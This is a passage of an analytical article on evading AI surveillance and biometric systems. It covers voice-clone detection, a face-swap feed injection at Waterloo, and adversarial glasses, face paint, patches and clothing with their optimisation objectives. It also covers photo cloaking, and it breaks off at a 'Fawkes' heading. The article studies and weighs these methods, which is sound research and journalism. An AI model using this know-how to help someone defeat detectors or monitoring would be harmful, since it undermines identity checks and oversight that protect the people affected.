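The standard test of newer detectors is ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation set of about 139,000 genuine and 542,000 fake recordings. The fakes come from 16 kinds of attack that are absent from the training data, and which their creators could tune against stand-in detection and verification systems. Seven of the 16 also use adversarial filters. Some filters hide the fake from the detector, some make speaker verification more likely to accept it, and one attack combines both. Four of the 12 audio conditions are limited to the bandwidth of a traditional phone call.

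Researchers often summarise a detector's results with the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. In October 2026, *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* reported a rate of 3.60% for its detector. The rate rose to 4.48% in the condition with real telephone and Bluetooth devices. It varied more between attacks, from 0.48% to 7.74%, and the hardest to detect was an ordinary voice clone with no adversarial filter.

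A month later, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reported an equal error rate of 0.14%. This detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes in 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with adversarial filters. It was weaker on one kind of synthetic speech and on audio that had been compressed twice. The best detectors can therefore handle the adversarial filters in this benchmark, but the result doesn't cover newer methods such as *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025).

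A system's results on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its results on another. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) tested a combined system and gave it a weighted error score, where zero is perfect. The system scored about 0.04 on the collection of recordings that supplied its training data and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

*Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) tested fake-speech detectors on Russian recordings put through A-law, an encoding that ordinary digital phone lines use in Europe and Australia. The best detector had an equal error rate of 23.7%, the most worrying result for a phone service. The language and the fakes may also have been unfamiliar to the detectors, so the encoding may not explain all of the errors.

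Suppose a service receives a million genuine calls and 100 calls from clones. At an equal error rate of 0.14%, the detector would wrongly reject 1,400 genuine calls and probably stop every clone. At 23.7%, it would reject 237,000 genuine calls and still accept about 24 clones. No benefits agency could turn away that many people, so it would have to loosen the threshold and let in more clones. Services Australia calls its voiceprint "secure, accurate and reliable", but its page gives no error rates that would show which case is closer to its own.

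### A voice and a customer number

The best argument for the Australian system is that it requires a customer number as well as a voice. A fraudster needs both the number and a recording of each victim, which makes large-scale fraud harder, especially against people who have never posted a video of themselves.

The defence is weaker against someone who has chosen a particular victim. The customer number appears on every letter, so it is hard to keep secret. A former partner, relative or carer may have both the letters and several voice messages from the victim. A data breach could also expose the number. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit which found that the agency's privacy incidents had risen from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, largely because of malicious actors. The figures don't show how many incidents exposed customer numbers, but they make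 it unwise to assume that customer numbers stay private. Once a fraudster has the number, nearly all the protection comes from the voice check.

Going back to security questions might not be safer, since a thief with someone's file may know their address and date of birth. A PIN has a clearer advantage because the customer can change it after a theft. The tax office lets people delete a voiceprint and enrol again, but the new one comes from the same voice, so an existing clone might still match it.

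Services Australia could keep voiceprints for low-risk enquiries and require a PIN or approval in an app before anyone can see bank details or order a card. The extra tests that Jongen mentioned may already do some of this. They didn't stop Evershed, but that may be because he was the real customer and nothing about his call seemed suspicious.

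## Avoiding recognition by police face-watchlist cameras

Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, presented an example of evasion at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in March 2026. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, he had added himself to a facial recognition watchlist at a busy London railway station. He then walked through the monitored area while software put the actor Tom Cruise's face over his own in the camera feed, and the system raised no alert.

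### Who ran the system

Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* identifies the station as Waterloo and the software as Corsight, and reports that Moore spoke to security staff there about a controlled test. ESET says that UK police also use the system. That fits Corsight, which the National Physical Laboratory tested for the police, but it doesn't mean that police ran the system or compiled the list. ID Tech Wire's *RSAC Talk Demonstrated Working Exploits Against Live Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) nevertheless calls the list a police watchlist.

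The system probably didn't belong to the British Transport Police. Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* reports that the force began its station trial on 11 February 2026, using software from the Japanese company NEC. Moore's talk was on the programme of a Birmingham conference ten months earlier. The listing, National Cyber Security Show's *Facing reality* (2025), announced that he would add himself to a watchlist and walk past undetected.

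That leaves the station's own security staff or Moore's team as the likely operators. In another part of the talk, a colleague ran Corsight while Moore walked around an office wearing camera glasses. The accounts also don't explain how the face-swapping software got between the camera and Corsight. Unless Moore broke into the network, which neither account suggests, either someone who controlled the feed let him alter it or he supplied the feed himself.

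### Why a passer-by couldn't do the same

The camera recorded Moore's real face, but software replaced it before the video reached Corsight, which would have computed an embedding close to Cruise's and found nobody similar on the list. Even a perfect face matcher would have raised no alert, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how well Corsight recognises faces. It is an injection attack on a camera network, and a wanted person walking through Waterloo has no access to the video needed to carry it out.

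Neither account reports how often the system recognised Moore without the swap. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Corsight missed about 11% of walks by people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, so a single walk without an alert could happen by chance, although the swap is a more likely explanation. ESET sells security products, and its article promoted the talk.

Tampering with a feed is still a real risk for police. An intruder could freeze the picture, but operators might notice that the crowd had stopped moving. A face swap changes only the face, so anyone watching would see an ordinary station with a different man walking through it.

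An attacker with the same access could produce false alerts by putting a wanted person's face on passers-by. Officers beside the camera would quickly see the mismatch, but many such alerts could keep them busy. The National Physical Laboratory mentions that a false alert may also leave a log entry placing a listed person somewhere they have never been. An attacker could create such an entry deliberately.

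Access to the video feed matters more as cameras move from police vans to street furniture, because remote monitoring sends video further and can give an intruder more places to intercept it. In October 2025, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, began a pilot in Croydon with cameras on lamp posts and feeds that staff could monitor remotely, according to the engineering institution IET. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force planned similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

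One defence is for each camera to sign its video with a secret key, so that the recognition software can reject frames altered in transit. Overlapping cameras also help, because an intruder would have to change every view consistently. Moore named multi-camera checks, side angles, rapid movement and extreme lighting as weak points of current deepfakes.

### Printed glasses

Someone without access to the feed has to change what the camera sees. The best-known early attempt is a pair of glasses with a printed pattern on the frames, which Sharif and colleagues demonstrated in 2016. They searched for a pattern $r$ that made this total as small as possible:

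$$\sum_{x\in X} M(x+r)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

In the first term, $M$ is low when the model misidentifies the wearer. The term sums $M$ over several photographs of the wearer, $X$, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one pose. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the other two terms.

The second term, total variation, measures smoothness by comparing each pixel with its neighbours:

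$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A pattern of isolated coloured dots has high total variation, and a camera a few metres away would blur it into something else. Smooth patches of colour have low total variation and change less. The third term, the non-printability score, penalises colours the printer can't reproduce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between that pixel's colour and every colour the printer can make, so the result is zero if the colour is printable.

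The researchers had white-box access to the recognition model, which a person facing a police camera lacks. Even if a design works, the wearer needs an accurate physical copy of it. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) cite the difficulty of making high-quality glasses and patches as a reason for trying something simpler.

Some accessories emit near-infrared light instead of carrying a printed pattern. Camera sensors can detect this light but people can't see it, so small lamps on a cap or a pair of glasses could alter the recorded face without drawing attention. Many cameras have infrared filters that can defeat this method by blocking the light before it reaches the sensor.

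### Face paint on twenty people

Borsukiewicz and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg designed simple geometric patterns that people could paint on their faces. Software adjusted each pattern, using one model at a time, to lower the similarity between photographs of painted and unpainted faces. The researchers intended each pattern to work on any face and to transfer to other models.

The researchers then painted the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. Some photographs showed a random pattern, to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the paint itself. The researchers compared the photographs using ten openly available face-recognition models.

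| Accuracy | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| Model the paint fooled most | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| Model the paint fooled least | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Model used to design the best pattern | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |

Random paint alone lowered average accuracy by less than five percentage points, so the design accounted for about three-quarters of the average loss. But the effect varied widely between models. Five of the ten stayed above 90% accuracy, including the one the researchers had used to create the pattern. A wearer who doesn't know which software the police use can't tell whether the paint will halve its accuracy or hardly affect it.

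When the researchers used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs of 32 people, average accuracy fell to 26.2%, compared with 80.2% on real faces. The simulations were still useful for ranking patterns, but they greatly overstated how well the patterns would work on someone walking past a camera.

The test conditions probably favoured the software in one respect, because the researchers photographed each person on a single day in good, consistent light. Police cameras compare a moving face with a photograph that may be years old. Those comparisons score lower even without paint, so the same paint could push more people below the threshold. Several participants also found that their phones wouldn't recognise them with the paint on, but this is the study's only evidence about deployed products, and it is anecdotal, with no count of attempts.

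### A phone screen and a commercial camera

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera whose model they couldn't inspect. Volunteers held a smartphone displaying a pattern close to their face. The researchers had tuned each pattern to the volunteer using three open models, hoping it would also work on the camera.

Five volunteers each tried five patterns, five times per pattern. The camera failed to identify the right person in 56% of trials with one version of the method and 48% with the other. Patterns from three older methods, shown on the same kind of screen, succeeded in only 24% to 28% of trials. Plain black or white screens and random patterns didn't prevent recognition, so hiding part of the face behind a phone wasn't enough.

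These rates are less precise than they would be with 125 independent trials per method. All five are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each pattern worked in either all five of its trials or none. The effective sample may therefore be closer to 25 patterns, which would make the gap between 56% and 48% a difference of two patterns. The version that kept the smoothness term from the printed glasses succeeded more often, even though the researchers expected that term to matter less on a screen.

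Unlike a police camera, this camera was checking enrolled users, as a door lock might, so a successful attack locked the volunteer out. Evading a watchlist is similar in that it also requires a low score against one's own stored picture. But a person at a door usually faces the camera, while a person in a street turns, moves and lowers their arm. The researchers also don't say how far the volunteer was from the camera, so the result may not hold across a street.

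### Compared with covering the face

Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. Their paint took five to ten minutes to apply and about as long to wash off, and a painted face is easy to notice. A full covering takes seconds and doesn't depend on guessing which recognition model is in use, because the software has no face to compare.

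A camera still detects a face when someone uses an adversarial pattern, which Leonenkova and colleagues measured and counted as an advantage of their method. This is useful at a locked door but matters little in front of a watchlist camera, which raises no alert when it finds no usable face. The pattern would help there only if officers were looking out for covered faces, and someone walking with a phone held to their face might attract attention too.

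Partial coverings are less reliable. Several volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's test wore sunhats or sunglasses, and the software still recognised listed people on 89% of all walks. The laboratory didn't publish a separate figure for people with hats or glasses. Recognition varied widely between days, with 84% on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. That nine-point gap is about as large as the drop that paint caused in the model used to design it.

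Neither paint nor a phone pattern has a published success rate against the software that British police use on the streets. The paint was tested on open models, and the phone pattern on one product built for a different purpose. Printed clothing that stops software from detecting a body is a separate method. Altering one's photographs online doesn't change a police custody picture.

### How the cameras perform on ordinary days

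The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on ordinary use. It lists nearly 300 deployments between 6 January and 16 October, which produced about 2,880 alerts from an estimated 4.6 million faces. The force confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, or about one for every 270,000 faces, and counted about 50 others as true without confirming them. The alerts led to roughly 1,500 arrests.

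The low false alert rate is largely due to a strict threshold. The force set it at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, with watchlists that mostly held 17,000 to 18,500 people. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had tested the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At 0.60, the software recognised 89% of listed people, according to Security Matters, and with a watchlist of 10,000 it produced one false match for every 6,000 people, according to Computer Weekly. At 0.64, it produced no false matches, even with 178,000 photographs on the list, according to Biometric Update.

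However, 89% is only an upper limit on the detection rate at the stricter setting of 0.64. Deployment records can't show the actual rate, because nobody logs a wanted person whom the software missed. If the rate were 89%, about 2,860 correct alerts would imply that wanted people walked past undetected around 350 times. At 80%, the number would be about 700. Neither estimate includes people who kept their faces out of view.

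The railway trial shows how little can be learned from a lack of alerts. In *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang (2026) reports that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the cameras, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the system had produced no correct alerts by June, after scanning 330,000 faces.

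At the Metropolitan Police's rate of roughly one true alert per 1,600 faces, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 true alerts. The difference could mean that the railway list was much shorter, that few people on it used those stations, or that the software missed them. Some may also have seen the warning signs and hidden their faces or taken another route. The published totals don't show which of these explanations apply.

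### What it would cost to catch people in disguise

A disguise lowers a person's score, so the obvious response is to lower the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's results for Corsight allow a rough estimate of the price. Its scale differs from NEC's, and the laboratory found that false alerts roughly halve for every 3.5 points added to the threshold. Lowering the threshold by $d$ points therefore multiplies them:

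$$\text{false alerts after}\approx\text{false alerts before}\times2^{\,d/3.5}$$

Suppose a disguise lowers every wearer's match score by 8 points. A disguised person facing a threshold of 55 then has the same chance of recognition as an undisguised person facing 63, and the recognition rate falls from 89% to 83%. To restore the original rate, the police would have to lower the threshold to 47. This would produce about five times as many false alerts, raising the number from about four to about 21 on a day with 25,000 passers-by and a watchlist of 18,000. If ten disguised people on the watchlist walked past that day, the lower threshold would lead the police to stop, on average, fewer than one more of them.

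The better the disguise, the more false alerts police would have to accept to catch the wearer. If a disguise lowered the wearer's match score by 15 points, police would need a threshold of 40, the lowest for which the laboratory gives detailed results. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, the false alert rate at that threshold is about one in 340, or more than 70 false alerts in the same crowd. The College of Policing suggests keeping the rate below one in 1,000 in most operations. Lowering the threshold would not help catch someone whose face the camera can't see.

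The extra false alerts would affect some groups more than others. At a threshold of 40, the same scaling gives a false-alert rate of about one in 100 for Black women and about one in 3,300 for white people. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory judged Corsight inequitable at a threshold of 50, the highest setting at which the differences between groups were statistically significant.

Even under strict settings, the few false alerts may be unevenly spread across ethnic groups. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 annual report involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether it was depends partly on the ethnic makeup of the people who walked past the cameras. If 40% of them were Black and the alerts were independent,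 eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance only about 1% of the time.

The police could instead keep the threshold unchanged and add more photographs of each wanted person, taken at different ages or with different hair and glasses. The National Physical Laboratory cites guidance that extra pictures can improve the likelihood of a match. Doubling the number of photographs would roughly double the false alerts, about the same increase as lowering Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points. The extra photographs might help if the person has grown a beard or the custody picture is old, but a photograph of the person's bare face would help less against a pattern designed to lower that face's match score.

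## Printed patterns that hide people from camera software

Some surveillance systems detect bodies instead of faces. A *person detector* draws a box around each human figure in a picture, and other software can then count the figures, follow them from frame to frame or alert the police when one is lying on the ground. Glasses or paint that lower a face-match score have little effect on a detector that uses the whole figure. People who want to avoid detection have tried printing patterns on their clothes.

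Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes a demonstration by the artist Simon Weckert. On a giant screen showing a live camera feed, software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box disappeared when Koebler held up Weckert's shirt, which is printed with blurry green and pink shapes, and came back when Koebler pulled the shirt away. Weckert designed the shirt after Berlin police installed their first object-recognition cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. Weckert objects that the cameras could send officers to homeless people who are lying down.

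Holding a shirt flat in front of a camera is an easy test for a printed pattern. When someone wears the shirt, the cloth folds, and a street camera sees it from further away and usually from above.

### From two thousand boxes to one person

The best-known early attack was on YOLOv2, an openly available detector. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how the detector works. It divides a picture into cells of 32 × 32 pixels and proposes five boxes of different shapes for each cell, so a picture 640 pixels square produces 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 boxes. Each box has a position, a size, an *objectness* score that estimates how likely it is to contain any object, and class scores that estimate whether that object is a person, a dog or something else.

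The software discards every box that scores below a cut-off. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same person, so a step called *non-maximum suppression* keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that this step makes detectors hard to fool. Suppose three boxes around Ana score 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and the cut-off is 0.40. The software normally keeps the first box and deletes the other two. If a pattern on her coat lowers only the first score to 0.20, the software keeps the second box instead and still detects her. The pattern hides her only if all three scores fall below 0.40, and a real detector may have hundreds or thousands of boxes that overlap her.

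### Designing a patch

Thys and colleagues looked for a printable square, or *patch*, that would lower these scores for anyone who held it. They searched for the pattern that made this total as small as possible:

$$L=L_{obj}+\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}$$

The first term, $L_{obj}$, is the highest objectness score in the picture. Lowering it deals with the replacement problem because once one box's score drops, the box with the next highest score becomes the target. The other two terms do the same jobs as in the printed glasses. The non-printability score, $L_{nps}$, here adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour, and the total variation, $L_{tv}$, keeps the pattern smooth. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of printability and smoothness relative to hiding.

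The search began with a square of random pixels. Software pasted it onto every person in a set of street photographs, ran the detector and calculated how to change each pixel of the patch to reduce the total. This calculation required white-box access to the detector.

To prepare the patch for printing and filming, the software altered it at random each time before pasting it. It rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, resized it, added noise, and changed its brightness and contrast.

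The researchers measured *recall*, the share of people whom the detector finds. They took the detector's own boxes on unaltered photographs as the correct answers, so recall started at 100%. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87.1% because it covered part of the body, and the most effective designed patch lowered it to 26.5%. When a patch failed to hide someone, it was usually off-centre.

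Lowering the "person" score instead of the objectness score worked much less well, leaving recall at 77.6%. That approach tends to make the detector label the person as something else. In one version that combined the two scores, the patch resembled a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch would be less effective against a detector that wasn't trained to recognise teddy bears.

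These figures are now historical. They all come from photographs with a patch pasted in digitally. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch about 40 cm square, but they didn't count how often it worked. They found that the patch worked poorly against detectors with a very different design. Long, Jiang and colleagues tried the 2019 method on four other detectors, using the same collection of photographs, and it hid only 25% to 35% of people (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, 2025).

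### Posters, paper dolls and sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues followed a pattern all the way from a digital file to a garment. Their method put pressure on every proposed box at once, not only the highest-scoring one:

$$L_{obj}=\sum_i \max\{S_i+1,\,0\}^2$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of box $i$, and a score above zero counts as a detection. A box that scores 2 adds 9 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.25, and one that scores −1 or below adds nothing. Boxes already safely below the cut-off therefore don't affect the search.

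They measured the digital results by *average precision*, a score out of 100 that combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, averaged over all confidence cut-offs.

| Detector under attack | No patch | Plain grey patch | Patch designed on YOLOv2 | Patch designed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 22.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 18.1 | 40.2 |
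| Faster R-CNN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 23.5 |

The patch made for YOLOv2 also worked on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, and reduced its performance slightly more than the patch that the researchers had made for Faster R-CNN itself. The results with the grey square show that simply covering the torso accounts for a good part of the loss.

The patches were less effective when printed and photographed than in digital tests. The researchers printed ten posters, including some ordinary images for comparison, and took 630 photographs at 15 locations. The designed posters still hid people better than the ordinary ones, but they made one version of Faster R-CNN only slightly worse. Holding the best poster upside down removed most of its effect, although the colours and shapes were the same. The pattern must therefore exploit something specific in the detector, and a busy design alone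 isn't enough.

To find out how the camera weakened the patterns, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people, dressed these paper dolls in small printed patches and photographed them again. The patches on the dolls worked only a little better than the posters. Since the paper copies were accurate, the team blamed most of the loss of effectiveness on the imaging process, such as the camera's automatic corrections, the limited number of pixels and compression.

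Fooling detectors with clothes was harder still. In 360 photographs taken at ten locations, sweatshirts printed with the pattern designed against YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time, and they worked poorly against others. Smaller prints were less effective than large ones. Simulating how cloth crumples while designing the pattern unexpectedly made it less effective, probably because it made the search for a good pattern too difficult. The posters easily fooled one detector, but the shirts did not, possibly because a patterned shirt resembles clothes in the detector's training pictures and a poster does not. Weckert's demonstration may therefore not show how well the shirt works when worn, because Koebler held it up like a poster.

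A success rate of half of all photographs can't be compared directly with a fall in average precision from 63.6 to 10.7. The fall in average precision also overstates how well the patterns hide people. When a detector did find someone in a patterned shirt, it often drew several boxes around parts of the body, which lowers average precision even though a guard would still get an alert.

### A newer patch and eight detectors

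In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch that works on detectors the attacker hasn't seen. They searched for a pattern that lowers the "person" scores, pushes the remaining boxes away from the body's real position, and interferes with the step that removes overlapping boxes. They reasoned that a detector can recover from an attack on one of these stages if the others still work.

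They tested it digitally on eight detectors: Faster R-CNN and seven versions of YOLO, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9. Whichever detector the patch was designed on and whichever it attacked, average precision fell from 100, again by definition, to below 45. When the patch attacked the same detector it was designed on, average precision fell to 0.9 for YOLOv2, 7.0 for YOLOv9 and 28.4 for Faster R-CNN, on the photographs that Thys and colleagues had used. Newer detectors are therefore not immune, at least when the pattern reaches them as an undistorted digital file.

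In the physical trials, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square. They stood 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For example, 18 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 99%.

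The short distances are a bigger limitation. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but a person that close could almost touch the camera. The patch would have to be 2.4 metres wide to look as large at 15 metres as it did at 1.5.

### Staying hidden for a whole walk

All the success rates so far come from single pictures, but working surveillance systems follow people over time. Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange tests of these attacks in five successive stages: digital pictures, short-range laboratory trials, trials with varied distances and cameras, tracking over many frames, and systems that combine visible and thermal cameras. Most studies cover only the early stages.

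Suppose a patch hides someone in 80% of frames, and treat each frame as an independent trial. The chance of staying hidden for 25 frames, about one second of video, is

$$0.8^{25}\approx0.004$$

or 0.4%. To have a 90% chance of getting through that second, the wearer would need a patch that worked in 99.6% of frames.

Neighbouring frames look alike, so failures come in clusters, for instance while the wearer is turning. The 0.4% figure therefore understates the wearer's chances, by an amount that depends on how quickly conditions change.

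How well a patch works also depends on what the system does with a detection. An alarm might go off after a single detection, but a *tracker*, the software that links boxes in successive frames into one person's path, usually waits for more. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives a recommended setting for video with 30 frames a second, in which the tracker starts a new path after six detections in a row and keeps an existing path through 60 frames without one. The table applies the six-frame rule to the same imaginary patch.

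| How often conditions change | Hidden for all 25 frames | Seen six times in a row, which starts a path |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame (independent) | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Every five frames | 33% | 13% |
| Once a second | 80% | 20% |

When detections cluster in time, the wearer is less likely to trigger an alarm that needs one detection but more likely to be picked up by a tracker that needs six. Even with clustering, the wearer is unlikely to go undetected for long. If conditions change once a second and the wearer has an independent 80% chance of being missed each time, the chance of going undetected throughout a 30-second walk is $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%.

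A patch works less well if the tracker was already following the wearer, perhaps because it detected them before the patch came into view. The tracker estimates the wearer's speed, predicts where they will be in the next frame and looks for a box near that spot. If no box appears, it keeps predicting their position for up to two seconds, or 60 frames. A single detection restarts the count, so the patch has to fail in fewer than one frame in 60. Jia and colleagues therefore estimate that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate above 98%. At exactly 98%, if frames are independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row is only about 30%. They studied video from cars, but surveillance software uses the same kind of tracker.

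*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much patches disturb tracking by counting how often the tracker gave a person a new number, as a share of the most switches possible. On one set of videos, the patch from Thys and colleagues scored 7.4%, although it did a lot of damage to the detections. A patch designed against the tracker scored 79.5%. It produces a false box that overlaps the wearer, and the tracker then attaches the wearer's number to that box. This breaks the record of where someone has been, but the system still reports a person, or even two.

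### Cameras overhead, behind and in the infrared

The printed versions of these tracking patches worked at distances of 0.8 to 4.1 metres. The wearer generally had to face within 15 degrees of the camera, although one of the three patches worked at up to 30 degrees.

Surveillance cameras rarely offer such a view. A camera mounted 3.5 metres above the ground looks down on a patch worn on the chest at 1.3 metres. When the patch is 4.1 metres from the lens, the camera sees it from about 32 degrees above, and the angle gets steeper as the wearer approaches. If a downward view weakens a patch as much as a sideways turn does, the wearer is always either too far away or at too steep an angle.

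Patterned clothing is harder to use against more than one camera. A camera behind the wearer can't see a pattern on the chest, so the pattern has to go all the way round, and it has to work from the side, where an arm covers much of it. If a pattern has an 80% chance of fooling each of four cameras independently, it fools all four at once only 41% of the time. The published tests described here used one view at a time, so they don't show how well patterned clothing would work in a station with overlapping cameras.

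A printed pattern that works by day can also be useless against the thermal cameras that many sites use at night, because ink hardly changes the temperature of a shirt. If a system has both kinds of camera, the pattern could even draw attention to its wearer. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the two as a warning sign, such as when the thermal camera shows a human shape where the ordinary camera detects nobody.

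Researchers have begun to attack ordinary and thermal cameras together. Long and colleagues' paper on thermally activated clothing describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on its heating. Ordinary cameras then see a coloured pattern, and thermal cameras see a warm one. In trials in a lift, a street, a room and a shopping mall, the shirt hid its wearer more than 80% of the time.

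That result is stronger than those from the group's digital tests, in which the visible pattern hid between 38% and 54% of people, depending on the detector. One likely reason is that the researchers made shirts only from the ten patterns that had done best digitally. The rate of just over 80% is also close to that of the imaginary patch above, which would work well in a single photograph but poorly during a walk through a station.

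### Anti-surveillance clothing on sale

Several companies already sell patterned clothes to the public. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the well-known computer security writer Schneier (2026) calls the idea cool but worries that it is "mostly security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. Schneier objects that nobody has seriously tested the clothes, and that even a garment that passed a test could stop working when the software changes.

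Evidence from testing is limited. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* describes an informal trial in which a journalist walked past a home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a human. The camera sent no alert when the journalist wore clothes from two of the makers, but the same garments failed against a program that recognises body poses. The review also notes that the Italian label Cap_able, whose most expensive garment costs $770, checks its designs against the open detector YOLO. Neither the home camera nor YOLO is the system that a police force uses, though both are reasonable places to start testing.

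Research results also vary too much for a buyer to rely on. Long and colleagues found that the 2019 method hid about 31% of people from YOLOv5. Yan and colleagues tested the same method on the same detector and collection of photographs, and reported that average precision fell from 100 to 13. The two groups used different measures and may have prepared the patches differently, but their papers would give a shopper very different ideas of what a shirt can do.

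Software updates can defeat a printed pattern, but they don't always. When Wu and colleagues trained a new copy of YOLOv2 from scratch, their patch worked slightly better on it than on the original. Switching to a different kind of detector is a greater risk to the wearer, as the sweatshirt patterns showed by transferring poorly. The wearer also can't tell when the software has changed. A supplier can update thousands of cameras overnight and could add photographs of popular patterns to the training data.

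The label "facial recognition" is also misleading because most of these patterns target software that detects bodies, and a jumper leaves the face bare. Watchlist cameras search a frame directly for faces, so they don't need to find the body first. That may be why the vendor NtechLab says its product works anyway. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports the claim, which NtechLab has a commercial interest in making.

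Makers also defend the clothes as a statement, whatever their success rate. Adversarial Apparel's sales page *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* promises that the shirts will disrupt face recognition and object detection, but also describes them as "a statement of refusal". Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, told The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* that the collection's intended message is "I'm invisible to AI, but I'm so visible to other people". Schneier's post quotes a similar defence from someone named Bell, who concedes that the products are untested and calls fashion "a visible sign of resistance".

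This is a fair defence of the clothes as protest. Weckert's shirt drew attention to the cameras at Kottbusser Tor whether or not it would fool them. But it doesn't address Schneier's main worry, that some people will rely on the clothes. If the pattern fails, a protester who wants to be noticed loses little, but someone who is hiding from a violent partner in the police, or who attends a banned demonstration because they think the cameras can't detect them, could lose a great deal. A loud pattern also makes them easier for people to spot.

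## Altering online photographs to defeat face-search databases

A face-search service can let the police identify almost anyone whose photographs are on the web, not only people on a watchlist. Some people have tried to spoil these services' databases by *cloaking* their photographs, which means altering them slightly before posting them.

### How a face-search service finds a stranger

Clearview AI, a US company whose customers include police forces, uses software to copy photographs automatically from public web pages, a practice called *scraping*. *SoK*, a review of tools against face recognition by Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), reports that by 2020 the company had collected more than 3 billion pictures and could recognise hundreds of millions of people without their consent.

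A face-search service turns each face into an embedding and stores it with the person's identity. When an officer uploads a new picture, the software computes its embedding and returns the stored photographs with the closest embeddings. Suppose a street camera's picture of Ana has a similarity score of 0.80 with her holiday photographs. If cloaking shifts the embeddings of those photographs enough to lower the score to 0.10, the search will probably return strangers. Ana doesn't have to wear anything unusual, because cloaking changes her holiday photographs and not the camera's picture.

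Wenger and colleagues divide face recognition into five stages and sort the tools by the stage they disrupt.

| Stage | What the operator does | Ways to disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects photographs | Blocking scrapers, withholding photographs, hiding from cameras |
| 2 | Finds and prepares the faces | Patterns that prevent detection |
| 3 | Trains the model that computes embeddings | Altering much of the training data |
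| 4 | Builds the database of known people | Cloaking |
| 5 | Matches a new picture against the database | Printed glasses, make-up, projected light |

Cloaking has practical advantages over the alternatives. One person posts too few photographs to disrupt the training in stage 3, and has to wear a stage 5 disguise wherever there might be a camera. But cloaking affects only photographs that the user controls, and governments also fill databases with passport and driving-licence pictures. The same review reports that the FBI's face recognition database covers nearly 200 million US residents because it has access to licence photographs in many states.

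### Fawkes

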